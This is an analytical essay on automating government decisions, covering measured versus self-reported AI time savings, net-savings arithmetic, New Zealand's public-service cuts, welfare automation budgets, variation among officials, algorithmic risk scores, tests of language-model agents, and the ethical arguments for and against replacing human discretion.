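Trials can measure time savings instead of guessing them, though most have relied on asking people. The largest British trial gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, to 20,000 civil servants in the last three months of 2024. In results published by the Government Digital Service in June 2025, users estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6 per cent of a working day, compared with the Tony Blair Institute's estimate of 20 per cent. The trial had no comparison group.

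The Department for Business and Trade tested the same product with 1,000 licences over the same months and published its evaluation in August 2025. Users kept diaries, and evaluators also observed a small number of staff doing set tasks with and without the assistant. Staff using the assistant summarised reports faster and better. They made slides about seven minutes faster but to a lower standard, and they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed staff with and without Copilot and estimated that it saved 19 minutes a day, again based on what people reported.

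Today's tools are much better than those of late 2024, so these figures probably understate what an assistant can now save. But self-reported time is still no more reliable than it was then. None of the three trials measured minutes saved per administrative decision, which is the number a benefits or licensing agency needs. The AI Security Institute has piloted a stronger design, in which people drawn from the British workforce do benchmark tasks under controlled conditions.

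An agency can estimate its own savings by timing a few hundred cases before and after automating, and comparing the change with that at a similar office that has not automated. Many agencies would first have to find out what a decision costs them now. Beyond the Vote (2025) quotes a finding by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that departments have neither the obligation nor the incentive to collect such detailed costs.

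### From gross to net savings

Suppose an agency makes one million decisions a year, and software saves ten minutes on each. At £30 an hour, the time saved is worth £5 million. Officials check 5 per cent of the decisions, spending 30 minutes on each. The system costs £1.5 million a year, and each wrong decision costs £150 to correct.

| | 2% of decisions wrong | 1% of decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|
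| Staff time saved | £5.00m | £5.00m |
| Checks on 50,000 cases | −£0.75m | −£0.75m |
| System | −£1.50m | −£1.50m |
| Corrections | −£3.00m | −£1.50m |
| **Net result** | **−£0.25m** | **+£1.25m** |

The project breaks even at an error rate of about 1.8 per cent. A business case that gives only the £5 million therefore leaves out the error rate, which determines whether the project saves money.

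Officials also make mistakes, so a fair comparison counts only the errors the system adds. If officials already get 1 per cent of cases wrong, and their errors cost the same as the system's, a system that gets 2 per cent wrong adds 10,000 errors rather than 20,000, and the agency gains £1.25 million. An agency cannot make this adjustment unless it has measured its officials' error rate.

The agency also pays to correct only the errors it discovers. Its 5 per cent sample will include about 1,000 of the 20,000 wrong decisions, and the agency will learn of the others mainly when applicants complain. If half of the 20,000 are never discovered, the agency will spend £1.5 million less on corrections and record a gain of £1.25 million, the same as if the system had made half as many mistakes. An agency can therefore increase its apparent savings by making it harder to complain.

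The £5 million is also not necessarily a cash saving. Saving ten minutes a million times frees up the working time of about 98 full-time staff. If the agency keeps all 98 and has them clear a backlog, people wait less but the wage bill stays the same.

Budgets usually omit costs that the agency moves to applicants. Suppose the new system's online form takes each of the million applicants five minutes longer, and the 1 per cent who get a wrong decision (10,000 people) each spend six hours getting it corrected. At £10 an hour, the longer form costs applicants £0.83 million and the corrections cost them £0.6 million. The total of £1.43 million turns the £1.25 million gain into a loss of about £0.18 million, before counting the harm to anyone who goes without money while waiting for a correction. Counting applicants' time can also favour automation, because a form that the agency fills in from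 its own records might save every applicant five minutes. Small changes to each form add up, since the average British adult already spends a week and a half each year on government bureaucracy, according to the government's digital review.

### New Zealand's 8,700 posts

New Zealand's government decided how much to save before it had much of this information. In May 2026 the finance minister, Nicola Willis, announced that the government would cut the core public service by about 8,700 posts, or 14 per cent, to 55,000 by mid-2029 and require agencies to adopt AI faster. Teachers, doctors and the police were among those exempt. *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts* (Tilo, 2026) puts the expected saving at NZ$2.4 billion over four years. Most agencies would lose 2 per cent of their operating budgets in the first year and 5 per cent in each of the next two, according to the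 Global Government Forum's *New Zealand government announces plan to cut nearly 9,000 public service jobs* (2026).

Willis argued that the public service had become unaffordable. Newsday (2026) reported that it had grown from 48,000 to 63,000 people under the previous Labour government, and that the cut would bring it back down from 1.2 to 1 per cent of the population. Willis also blamed outdated back offices on a "dangerously slow" take-up of digital tools and AI, and promised to spend the savings on priorities such as health, education and defence.

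RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026) describes sixteen official documents that show how the government arrived at 55,000. In April officials were working towards 60,000 when the public service minister, Paul Goldsmith, told them to think about 55,000 as a starting point. They replied that this could increase the risks to performance and advised allowing two more years. The Public Service Commissioner, Sir Brian Roche, backed the earlier date and wanted ministers to treat the cut as a minimum, so that the government would get the full value of AI. RNZ found little detailed modelling of the savings or of what more AI would cost. Unlike the British analysts, who built up a rough total from individual tasks, New Zealand set the total first and left chief executives to find the tasks.

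Some of the strongest criticism came from the government's own advisers. Tilo reports that Cabinet papers warned that gains from AI could be slow to arrive and that a tight cap might lead agencies to hire more contractors. The Public Service Commission told ministers that many back-office staff support frontline services indirectly. In *The push for a smaller public service*, Allen, Boston and Macaulay add that trials of AI have shown promise only in narrow settings, and that agencies would lose expertise just when they needed more of it to oversee new systems. They also dispute the 1 per cent norm. The country had 88,000 public servants for 3.3 million people in 1985, and 35,000 for 3.67 million in 1995. The Public Service Association, the main union, accepts that AI can make its members more productive but argues in *Government Cuts* (2026) that no country has evidence of AI replacing public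 workers on this scale.

There are no savings to measure yet. The core public service had 63,912 full-time posts at the end of June 2026. The election on 7 November left a caretaker government in office, and agencies had to submit their plans for cuts by 27 November. According to the Public Service Association's *Revealed* (2026), the Commission has withheld the plans and says no decisions have been made.

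The Commission has proposed cutting the permanent posts in the agency that leads the government's digital work from 158 to 113, according to NEWS WIRE's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third of New Zealand* (2026). If that goes ahead, other agencies will have less help introducing the software that is supposed to make up for their own lost staff. In *PSA says Greens public service announcement necessary to start rebuild* (2026), the Public Service Association, a union, blames earlier job cuts at the welfare ministry for 14,450 people having their benefits wrongly reduced or stopped. The errors would be a serious harm if the cuts caused them, but the union's statement does not establish that they did.

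### Whose money the welfare ministry expects to save

A year earlier, the same government had included savings from automated decisions in its Budget. A table in the Ministry of Social Development's *Updating Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Use in MSD Processes* shows operating costs of NZ$50,000 over the first two years, followed by savings of NZ$21.2 million in 2026/27, NZ$52.6 million in 2027/28 and NZ$84.2 million in 2028/29. The total is NZ$157.9 million, and the ministry would also spend NZ$8.3 million on capital.

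The Ministry of Social Development's *Budget 2025 update and bilateral advice* (2024) classes the expected savings from automation, then estimated at NZ$163.1 million over five years, as lower spending on benefits and related payments. A reader could easily mistake them for savings in staff time, because the minister's talking points in the same briefing describe automation as a way to free staff for conversations about employment. But the ministry expected the changes to increase demand on frontline staff, and proposed to pay for the extra staff and IT out of the benefit savings.

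The ministry's fact sheet suggests that automation would save money by using coded rules to trigger benefit reviews, ask people for information, confirm their eligibility and, in some cases, stop their payments. The ministry would also stop automating decisions on food grants, dental grants and some reapplications for temporary support, and involve staff in them again. The table does not separate the savings from these two changes, so part of the "automation" saving may come from staff checking claims that software used to approve.

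Lower benefit spending can be a legitimate saving. The ministry did not change who is eligible, and earlier reviews can prevent overpayments that claimants would later have to repay. It also promised that a person would review any automated decision that a client challenged. But spending falls by the same amount whether the software stops a payment correctly or by mistake, so the Budget table doesn't show how much of the saving comes from mistakes. To show that, the ministry would have to check a random sample of stopped benefits and publish how many it should have kept paying.

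### When the saving is already in the budget

When a government budgets for a saving in advance, correcting a mistake later can put it over budget. Suppose that in 2028 the New Zealand ministry finds that its software, which can make more of these decisions under a law passed in May 2026, is wrongly stopping too many benefits. The ministry wants an official to consider each case first. It would have to hire and train the officials, and tell the finance minister that benefit spending might exceed the budget by up to NZ$84 million a year. Much of that excess could be money that people were legally entitled to all along, but it would look like an overspend in the accounts.

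Other programmes may depend on the savings from automation by the time anyone tries to restore human review. In the Ministry of Social Development's *Budget 2025* (2025), officials prepared the minister to propose using NZ$40 million of the automation savings over four years for school breakfasts, children's jackets and parenting programmes. If the finance minister had agreed, restoring human review later would have required new money or cuts to these programmes. Australia's budget had also included projected savings from Robodebt, a scheme that raised welfare debts automatically.

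Staff savings create a similar trap. If the agency in the worked example gives up its £5 million and the 98 staff, and then finds that 2 per cent of its decisions are wrong, it would have to ask for the £5 million back to restore the old process. It would also need months to recruit and train people, while the errors continued. Keeping the system loses only £0.25 million a year on paper, so managers have a strong reason to leave it running.

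The British Treasury has been more careful, leaving its headline figure of £45 billion out of the 2025 Spending Review. When MPs asked why, Jones (2025), in *Public Sector*, replied for the Treasury that the figure was a long-term estimate of potential benefits. But he added that every department must still deliver savings and efficiencies of at least 5 per cent by 2028-29. A department that relies on automation to meet that target is in effect budgeting for savings that automation has not yet delivered.

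Finance ministries have a reason to cut budgets before savings are confirmed, because agencies seldom volunteer to return money. Roche told his minister that New Zealand had tried before to find programmes it could stop, "with very limited success". A workable compromise is to set the date of the cut in advance but not its size. The agency in the example could keep its £5 million for the first year while it measured time saved, errors and corrections, then give up only the net saving. That would be £1.25 million at a 1 per cent error rate and nothing at 2 per cent. Waiting would also let the agency keep the staff it would need to return to the old process.

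## Comparing a system's judgement with an official's

An agency has to measure how often its officials are wrong and how much they disagree with each other before it can count only the errors that software adds.

### How much officials disagree

Some of the starkest figures on noise, the unwanted variation in how different officials, or the same official at different times, decide similar cases, come from American immigration courts. The agency that runs the courts says it assigns asylum cases at random within each court, so judges in the same court should receive similar mixes of strong and weak claims. *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), from TRAC, a research project that analyses federal records, compares judges who decided at least 100 cases in the fiscal years 2019 to 2024. In San Francisco, the most lenient judge denied 1.3 per cent of claims and the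 strictest denied 91.6 per cent. The median gap between a court's most lenient and strictest judges was 46.5 percentage points.

These gaps exaggerate what a typical applicant faces. The San Francisco figures cover 50 judges, and the most and least generous of them will be much further apart than two picked at random. Some judges also handle specialised lists of cases, so assignment is not fully random. But a disparity remains after adjusting for other influences on the outcome. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, made such adjustments in an earlier study of 19 courts. In 14 of them, people who had applied for asylum on their own initiative were at least four times as likely to succeed with the most generous judge as with the least generous.

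Disability benefits show the same problem. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, used differences between American examiners to study how benefits affect employment. They estimated that for 23 per cent of applicants, the decision depended on how strict the examiner was. About 1,500 judges heard appeals, and *Social Security Disability*, a conference paper, estimates that their allowance rates could differ by as much as 46 percentage points after controlling for the characteristics of claimants, judges and hearing offices.

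However, low noise does not show that decisions are good. The Washington Examiner's *Asylum denial rates reach all-time high under Trump* (2026) reports that immigration judges denied 94 per cent of the asylum claims they decided in June 2026, compared with 50 per cent in June 2024. A denial rate that high leaves judges less room to disagree with one another, but their decisions could still be wrong.

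### Testing both on the same cases

To compare officials with a system, an agency can draw a random sample of cases, ask several officials to decide each one without seeing the others' answers, and run the system on the same cases. A panel of experienced assessors then sets a reference answer. Suppose the panel gives Mrs Dale seven hours of care, and five officials give her 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Statisticians often combine the two ways of being wrong in one formula:

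average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the answers

The officials' average error is zero and their variance is 2, so they score 2. The council's points table always gives four hours, so it has no variance, but its error is always three hours and it scores 9. A better system that always gives six hours would score 1. It would beat the officials even though its answer is always an hour too low and their average is correct, because Mrs Dale gets one official's decision, not the average of all five.

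Squaring the errors counts a three-hour mistake nine times as much as a one-hour mistake, and counts an hour too few the same as an hour too many. A council that disagrees with either weighting should choose another measure before it sees the results. Where the law allows more than one answer, the panel should set a range and count any answer inside it as correct.

The system and the officials should each have the information they would have in practice. If the officials decide from the paper file, the test leaves out what one of them would have learned on a home visit, such as that a son works nights. A well-known American study of COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to predict reoffending, had a similar weakness. As *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts, the researchers Dressel and Farid showed 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants and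 asked who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. That is a poor result for an expensive product, but the participants were not judges and lacked the information a judge has, so the study does not show whether courts would do better without the tool.

### When the outcome is missing

An agency can often check predictions against what later happens instead of using a panel, but it may see the outcome only for people it treated one way. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have come back to court. If an algorithm would have released him, there is no outcome against which to score its decision. This is called the selective labels problem, and it makes a simple comparison of the judge and the algorithm impossible.

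Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made part of the comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Using records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, they trained an algorithm to predict from age, current charge and criminal history who would miss a court date. New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The researchers then used differences in leniency between judges, whose cases were assigned largely by chance.

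Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 180 of them miss court. A stricter judge with a similar 1,000 defendants releases 800, and 144 miss court. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk and picks the 100 riskiest to jail. Because all 900 were released, researchers can count how many of those 100 missed court. If 55 did, then 125 of the 800 people the algorithm would have released missed court, 13 per cent fewer than the stricter judge's 144. The method can test only policies stricter than the lenient judge's, since nobody knows whether the 100 defendants he jailed would have missed court.

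In a wider simulation, the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more missed dates. Judges had released almost half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest. The simulation used released defendants with similar records to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, so it relied on the assumption that judges had not seen warning signs missing from the data. Judges may also have had other aims, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups equally. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several of these aims and found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities.

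The study is still good evidence that judges misjudge risk, but it did not cover a court that used the algorithm. In later research on actual use, Albright (2024) found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a lenient recommendation itself raised lenient bail decisions by 50 per cent in marginal cases. Comparisons of judges who use a score must also hold the release rate fixed, because a judge who jails more people will record fewer missed court dates without predicting any better.

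Benefits agencies face the same problem when they look for fraud. If an agency investigates only the claims its software flags, it never discovers the fraud the software missed, and the software looks better than it is. The remedy is to investigate a random sample of all claims, including ones that look honest.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a score with low error rates can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2 per cent are fraudulent. Its software flags 80 per cent of the frauds and 5 per cent of the honest claims. That gives 1,600 correct flags from the 2,000 frauds and 4,900 false ones from the 98,000 honest claims. Only 1,600 of the 6,500 flags, or about one in four, are right. In general:

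share of flags that are right = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of all claims that are fraudulent), s is the share of fraudulent claims flagged, and f is the share of honest claims flagged. If the base rate fell to 0.2 per cent and the software stayed the same, only about one flag in 32 would be right.

This doesn't show up in overall accuracy. The software classifies 94.7 per cent of claims correctly, while a program that flagged nobody would be 98 per cent accurate and find no fraud. It is more useful to compare the software with other ways of choosing 6,500 claims to check. A random selection would find about 130 frauds, and the software finds twelve times as many. Whether it does better than the agency's investigators depends on how many frauds they would find in 6,500 claims they chose themselves.

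The agency can also move the threshold, the score above which the software flags a claim. The figures for the other two thresholds below are invented, but in general, catching more fraud this way means flagging more honest people.

| Threshold | Frauds flagged | Frauds missed | Honest claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,900 | 100 | 19,600 | 9% |
| Middle | 1,600 | 400 | 4,900 | 25% |
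| High | 1,200 | 800 | 980 | 55% |

Suppose each check costs £100 and each fraud found saves £1,000. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one finds 400 more frauds, worth £400,000, but requires 4,320 more checks, which cost £432,000. The agency would lose money on the change even before it counted the trouble caused to another 3,920 honest claimants.

All these figures depend on the error rates, which are hard to measure when fraud is rare. A random sample of 1,000 claims would contain about 20 frauds. If the software flagged 16 of them, the estimated detection rate would be 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent. A sample of 10,000 claims would narrow that range considerably.

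### What a prediction leaves undecided

A one-in-four chance of fraud may justify a letter asking for payslips, but it can't justify stopping the payment, because the legal test is whether this claimant committed fraud, not how often people like her do. The same would be true at 90 per cent. Even a perfect forecast of whether Mrs Dale will enter a nursing home would not show the council how much care she should have. She might be unlikely to enter one because her exhausted son looks after her, yet still be entitled to help today.

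People can also give different answers when asked to record facts than when asked to apply a rule. In the experiments in *Judging facts, judging norms*, people who only recorded whether certain facts were present found more violations than people who judged whether someone had broken the rule. A model trained on the factual labels would therefore find more violations than the people it was meant to imitate. The paper notes that courts already use predictions of reoffending to make decisions about bail, sentencing and probation.

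### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) turned such worries into a general case against predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals and making decisions about them based on those predictions. Mrs Dale's points table does not qualify, because people wrote its rules. Nor does a model trained to copy past care awards, because it predicts what officials would do, not what will happen to her.

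From 387 articles, reports and web pages they found 47 possible examples and chose eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS and the child-abuse score in Allegheny County. They tested each against seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, and tutoring will not change that.
- The data may measure the wrong thing. Courts want to know about crime, but the records show arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol.
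- The people in the training data may differ from those the system judges. In some places that use one American bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so the tool leads courts to detain too many people.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict at all. A formula with two facts about a defendant nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137.
- Errors may fall unequally on different groups. If two groups have different base rates, a score whose probabilities are accurate for both will generally flag different shares of their harmless members.
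- People need explanations and a way to challenge errors, and providing these uses up some of the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score, for instance by filling a job application with keywords.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in every case. They concluded that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify them by answering 27 questions. They state the thesis less strongly in the version published in 2024, where they write that these concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

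Wang and colleagues rated the evidence as only partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 combinations of system and objection, partly because companies disclosed so little. Faults in eight prominent systems also do not show that every other system has them, although the objections follow from steps that any developer has to take. *Against Predictive Optimization* adopts no particular theory of what makes power legitimate. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critiques of automated decisions often rely on underdeveloped notions of legitimacy, and that criticism seems fair here.

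A more practical reply is that officials have most of these faults too. A judge who sets bail also predicts, learns only from the people he releases, and may explain his decisions badly. Mullainathan, who worked on the bail study, and a co-author later argued that American criminal justice is inconsistent in its judgements, mistaken in its predictions and unequal in its effects. If that is the alternative, a flawed score might still be an improvement. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, since they allow that a system may be legitimate if every alternative either shares its faults or causes other serious harm. But they list alternatives that a comparison between judge and algorithm leaves out, such as simple written criteria or a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard.

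The two sides disagree most about how often a decision-maker lacks only a prediction. Kleinberg and other economists had compared some policy problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a good forecast is enough because the decision does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no such case in practice. The example of bail partly supports their view, because a court can help defendants turn up as well as jail those it expects to stay away, and a score that ranks defendants by risk does not show which of them would respond to help. This objection is weaker where an agency uses a score only to decide which files to open first, since the official who opens a file can still find out what the person needs.

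Some of the critics have since written a paper with researchers who study prediction, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). It treats a system in use as a policy change, which agencies should judge by its effects on people, whereas *Against Predictive Optimization* treats prediction and intervention as rivals.

### A better score or more staff

An agency that judges a score by its effects also has to ask what else the money could buy. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compared better predictions with giving more people access to help. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, applied the idea to programmes that search for the people in greatest need. They measure success by the share of those people whom the agency finds, and compare the two ways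 of raising it:

prediction-access ratio = extra share found by screening more people ÷ extra share found by predicting better

Suppose screening another 10 per cent of the population would find 20 more of every 100 people in need, while improving the model would find 10 more. The ratio of these gains is 2, so the agency should hire more staff if doing so costs less than twice as much as improving the model.

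The researchers tested this on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a model to predict how long people would stay unemployed, and it explained 15 per cent of the variation, which is typical for social outcomes. Of every 1,000 people who became unemployed, about 150 were still out of work a year later. An office that interviewed the 100 people predicted to stay unemployed longest would reach 42 of those 150, compared with 15 if it chose 100 people at random. Interviewing 250 would reach 84, and reaching three-quarters would take about 400 interviews. The model clearly helps, but the number of interviews an office can hold limits how much.

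In their mathematical model, better prediction matters most when the existing score explains almost none or almost all of the variation. Most real systems fall between these extremes, where a small increase in screening usually finds more people in need than an equal increase in the share of variation explained. The German data broadly matched this pattern. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper, and that a caseworker could explain to a jobseeker, found only 1 to 8 per cent fewer of the people in need than the complex model.

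Costs can reverse the result. An improved model may serve a whole country for a single payment, while extra interviewers need salaries every year. The calculation also assumes that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. This is reasonable for an offer of job advice but not for a fraud investigation, where screening more people means investigating more honest claimants. Finding someone in need is also only useful if the agency has help to offer. If Mrs Dale's council has no carers to send, she will not get the help she needs to get out of bed, even with a better score or more assessors.

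### Tests of language-model agents

The critique of predictive optimization mostly does not apply to language-model agents, because an agent that reads Mrs Dale's file and recommends seven hours is interpreting evidence rather than forecasting an outcome. An agency still has to compare the agent with officials, and published benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, offer little help.

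Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, searched about 1,300 papers for a benchmark suited to government work. It had to use realistic public sector tasks, link them as in a real process, and report cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No benchmark met all these criteria. Only 1.9 per cent of the papers reported fairness and 20.7 per cent reported cost. A language model did most of the sorting, and its classifications often differed from the researchers' on whether a benchmark tested a linked process. But it counted more benchmarks as meeting that criterion than they did, so its mistakes are unlikely to have hidden a suitable one. The review, published in January 2026, does not show that agents would have failed a suitable test.

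An agency can build its own test from the folders its staff already use. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten models this way in four invented workplaces, including a hospital planning its ward cover and a city dividing up a public budget. The files contained hidden problems, such as overdue reviews and gaps in the records. Across 2,400 runs, models given vague instructions such as "Do what you want" read the records 96.9 per cent of the time, but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent of runs. When told to write a summary of the files, they produced something in 86 per cent of runs but read the records in only half.

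These rates do not describe current agents. The ten models were small or already old by November 2026, and they could not ask questions, so runs in which they would have asked for instructions counted as inaction. Agents reported needing instructions in about a third of the open-ended runs. The more lasting result is that an agent can be active without being accurate. In an additional test, the researchers told agents to check the files for work that needed doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the hidden problems in 87 per cent of its runs, far more than any other model, but in 35 per cent it wrote a file that contradicted the records. A university that used the test to choose an admissions adviser picked one of the least productive models because nothing it wrote was wrong.

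Current models are much more accurate, but a single run can overstate how dependable they are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8 per cent. Small differences between models grew on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

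People are not perfectly consistent either. Four people each answered the original question in every group and were right 90.8 per cent of the time, but all four were right on only 63 per cent of the questions. The five best models answered the same question correctly four times running in 94 to 98 per cent of cases. The comparison is imperfect. The researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of the four people solved, which favoured the people, and had chosen questions that earlier models got wrong, which disadvantaged the models. It still suggests that the best models may now be more consistent than a group of officials on simple tasks. Misreading images caused 73 per cent of the models' remaining errors, so an agency that works from scanned forms or photographs should test the models on those separately.

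These puzzles are much simpler than a care assessment, but the council can use the same method. It could run Mrs Dale's file through an agent several times, changing details that should not matter, such as the order of the letters or the name of her street, and send the case to an official whenever the answers differ. This would catch only errors that vary between runs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt. To find errors of that kind, the council would need to have an official assess some of the same cases without seeing the agent's answer.

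## The ethical arguments for and against replacing discretion

Suppose Mrs Dale's council tests a language-model agent and finds that it comes within an hour of the expert panel's answer in 95 per cent of care cases, while the council's officials do so in 85 per cent. That is a strong but not decisive reason to use the agent. Mrs Dale might still want a person to hear her out, or ask who will be accountable for the other 5 per cent. Someone else might want software to decide even if it were no more accurate than the officials, because it would decide sooner or show no favouritism.

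### Arguments for replacing officials

Officials should treat like cases alike but often do not, as the differences between asylum judges' decisions show. Software that applies fixed rules always gives the same result for the same facts. If these premises are true, such software should replace officials wherever many cases are alike. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised this concern in *Noise* (2021), which treats unwanted variation as both unfair and inaccurate and includes rules and algorithms among the remedies. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on risk scores in criminal justice, adds that consistent decisions help people plan their lives.

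But the principle does not identify which cases are alike, as the Oxford researcher Reuben Binns points out in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019). Suppose Mrs Dale's neighbour also scores 7 points and lives with a son, but the neighbour's son is at home all day. Both women get four hours under the council's points table, yet their cases are different under a law about living safely at home. Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis warn in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (2021) that applying uniform criteria without considering the particular situation may be a misuse of discretion. Consistency is a reason to prefer software only if the software takes account of the facts that make cases different.

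Officials also have loyalties and dislikes. Boston's housing staff helped the tenants they favoured and lost other people's files. Software has no personal ties to applicants, and its designers can measure how it treats different groups and correct it for everyone at once, so replacing officials should reduce prejudice. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) supports this with the history of American federal sentencing. Judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial gaps widened too.

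But designers can build existing prejudices into software. Mitrou and colleagues note that a model trained on past decisions learns officials' stereotypes along with their experience. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to the argument that machines will decide better because humans decide badly. They argue that it overlooks how complex both human and machine decisions are, and that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. The case for replacing officials because they are prejudiced holds for an agency that checks its results by group and acts on what it finds. In an agency that does not, software may apply the same prejudice to everyone, without the exceptions a fair-minded official would have made.

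Delay harms people who need help, and software decides faster than officials. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, lists speed first among the benefits of automation in *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023). Suppose software using the points table can give Mrs Dale four hours of care a week today, while an official could visit in six weeks and give her the seven she needs. After twelve weeks she would have had 48 hours of care from the software's award or 42 from the official's. The totals are equal at fourteen weeks, and after that she is better off with the official. But if the council gives her four hours a week immediately and raises them to seven after the visit, she gets 66 hours in the first twelve weeks. The need for speed therefore supports a quick provisional award more than it supports removing the official. It doesn't support quick penalties, because the person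 penalised gains nothing from an early decision.

Another argument for replacing officials' judgement with coded rules is that people should be able to find out the rule by which the state judges them. An official may never reveal her real reasons, but anyone with access to coded rules can read them. Sales adds that programmers can make software leave a good audit trail, and Huq thinks reasons fixed in code may be harder to manipulate afterwards than the reasons a court gives.

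Programmers can make a system's rules open to inspection, but they have not always done so. In 2016 Arkansas stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and used an algorithm instead. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that the algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked, and neither its designers nor its vendors could or would explain it. Openness is therefore a reason to prefer a published points table to an official's unstated hunch, but also to prefer an official who must write down her reasons to a secret algorithm. Openness does not require automation, since a council can publish the criteria its officials use.

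Finally, public money spent on deciding cases can't be spent on care. Huq cites the American judge Henry Friendly, who observed that at some point the cost of another procedural safeguard substantially outweighs its benefit to individuals. If automation costs less, the argument goes, governments should automate and spend the savings on people's needs.

Whether this argument works depends on what the safeguard achieves, so a council cannot honestly use it until it has counted the safeguard's corrections. Suppose home visits to 1,000 applicants cost £120 each. Dropping them would save £120,000, enough to buy 5,000 hours of care a year at £24 an hour. If the visits correct one award in ten by three hours a week, they correct 15,600 hours a year, about three times what the saving would buy. If they correct only one award in fifty, they correct 3,120 hours, and the council could do more good by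 dropping most of the visits.

### Arguments for keeping them

The main argument against replacement is that individual justice requires officials to assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully do this. Aristotle, who supplied the maxim about like cases, also thought that general terms could not rightly settle some questions about human behaviour, and German lawyers call justice in the particular case *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*. A conventional system accepts a fixed range of inputs, so it gives two people with the same recorded features the same result, however finely its designers draw the categories. If justice requires attention to facts that nobody thought to ask about, a person should decide, because a person can notice them.

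One reply is that officials generalise too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that simple decision trees with a few cues could accurately model judges' bail decisions. If judges consider only a handful of facts, replacing them loses less individual justice than one might expect. But a model that predicts most decisions can still miss the rare cases in which a judge noticed something unusual, and Binns is concerned with those cases. His argument also applies only where the law allows the unusual fact to count. Huq points out that a driver's good reason for speeding is irrelevant under a fixed limit of 50 miles per hour but would matter under a rule to "drive reasonably".

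Language-model agents weaken the argument more, because they can use facts that don't fit on a form. But someone still has to notice the son's night shifts and write them down, so the agents weaken the case for a home visit less than the case for letting the visitor choose the hours.

Binns himself points out that an agency may apply human judgement unevenly. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to influence who asks for it. If Huq is right, a council that automates its awards but lets people ask for an official would give individual justice mainly to people who know how to demand it. The council might do better to choose which cases get human attention itself.

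Another argument is that the state owes people respect, which includes letting them explain themselves to someone who can understand and answer. If only a person can do that, people have a claim to a human decision. *The right to human decision* reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States have all endorsed such a right in some form. The philosopher John Tasioulas makes a related case for human judges, and notes in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2024) that he has long defended a strong role for equity and mercy in legal decisions.

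Huq examined the possible grounds for such a right and found none that justified it in general. He doubts that people always feel more respected by an official than by a machine, since an official may rank them hurriedly, air their faults or dislike them. Mrs Dale might rather tell a screen than a stranger that she cannot wash herself. States also often act without giving reasons, as when a supreme court declines to hear an appeal. He thinks mercy is a poor foundation for a right because nobody is entitled to it.

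Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that the right question is whether the system was flawed, not whether it erred in her case. Human reviewers might introduce more errors than they remove, and correcting cases one by one might delay repairs to the system. He would give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

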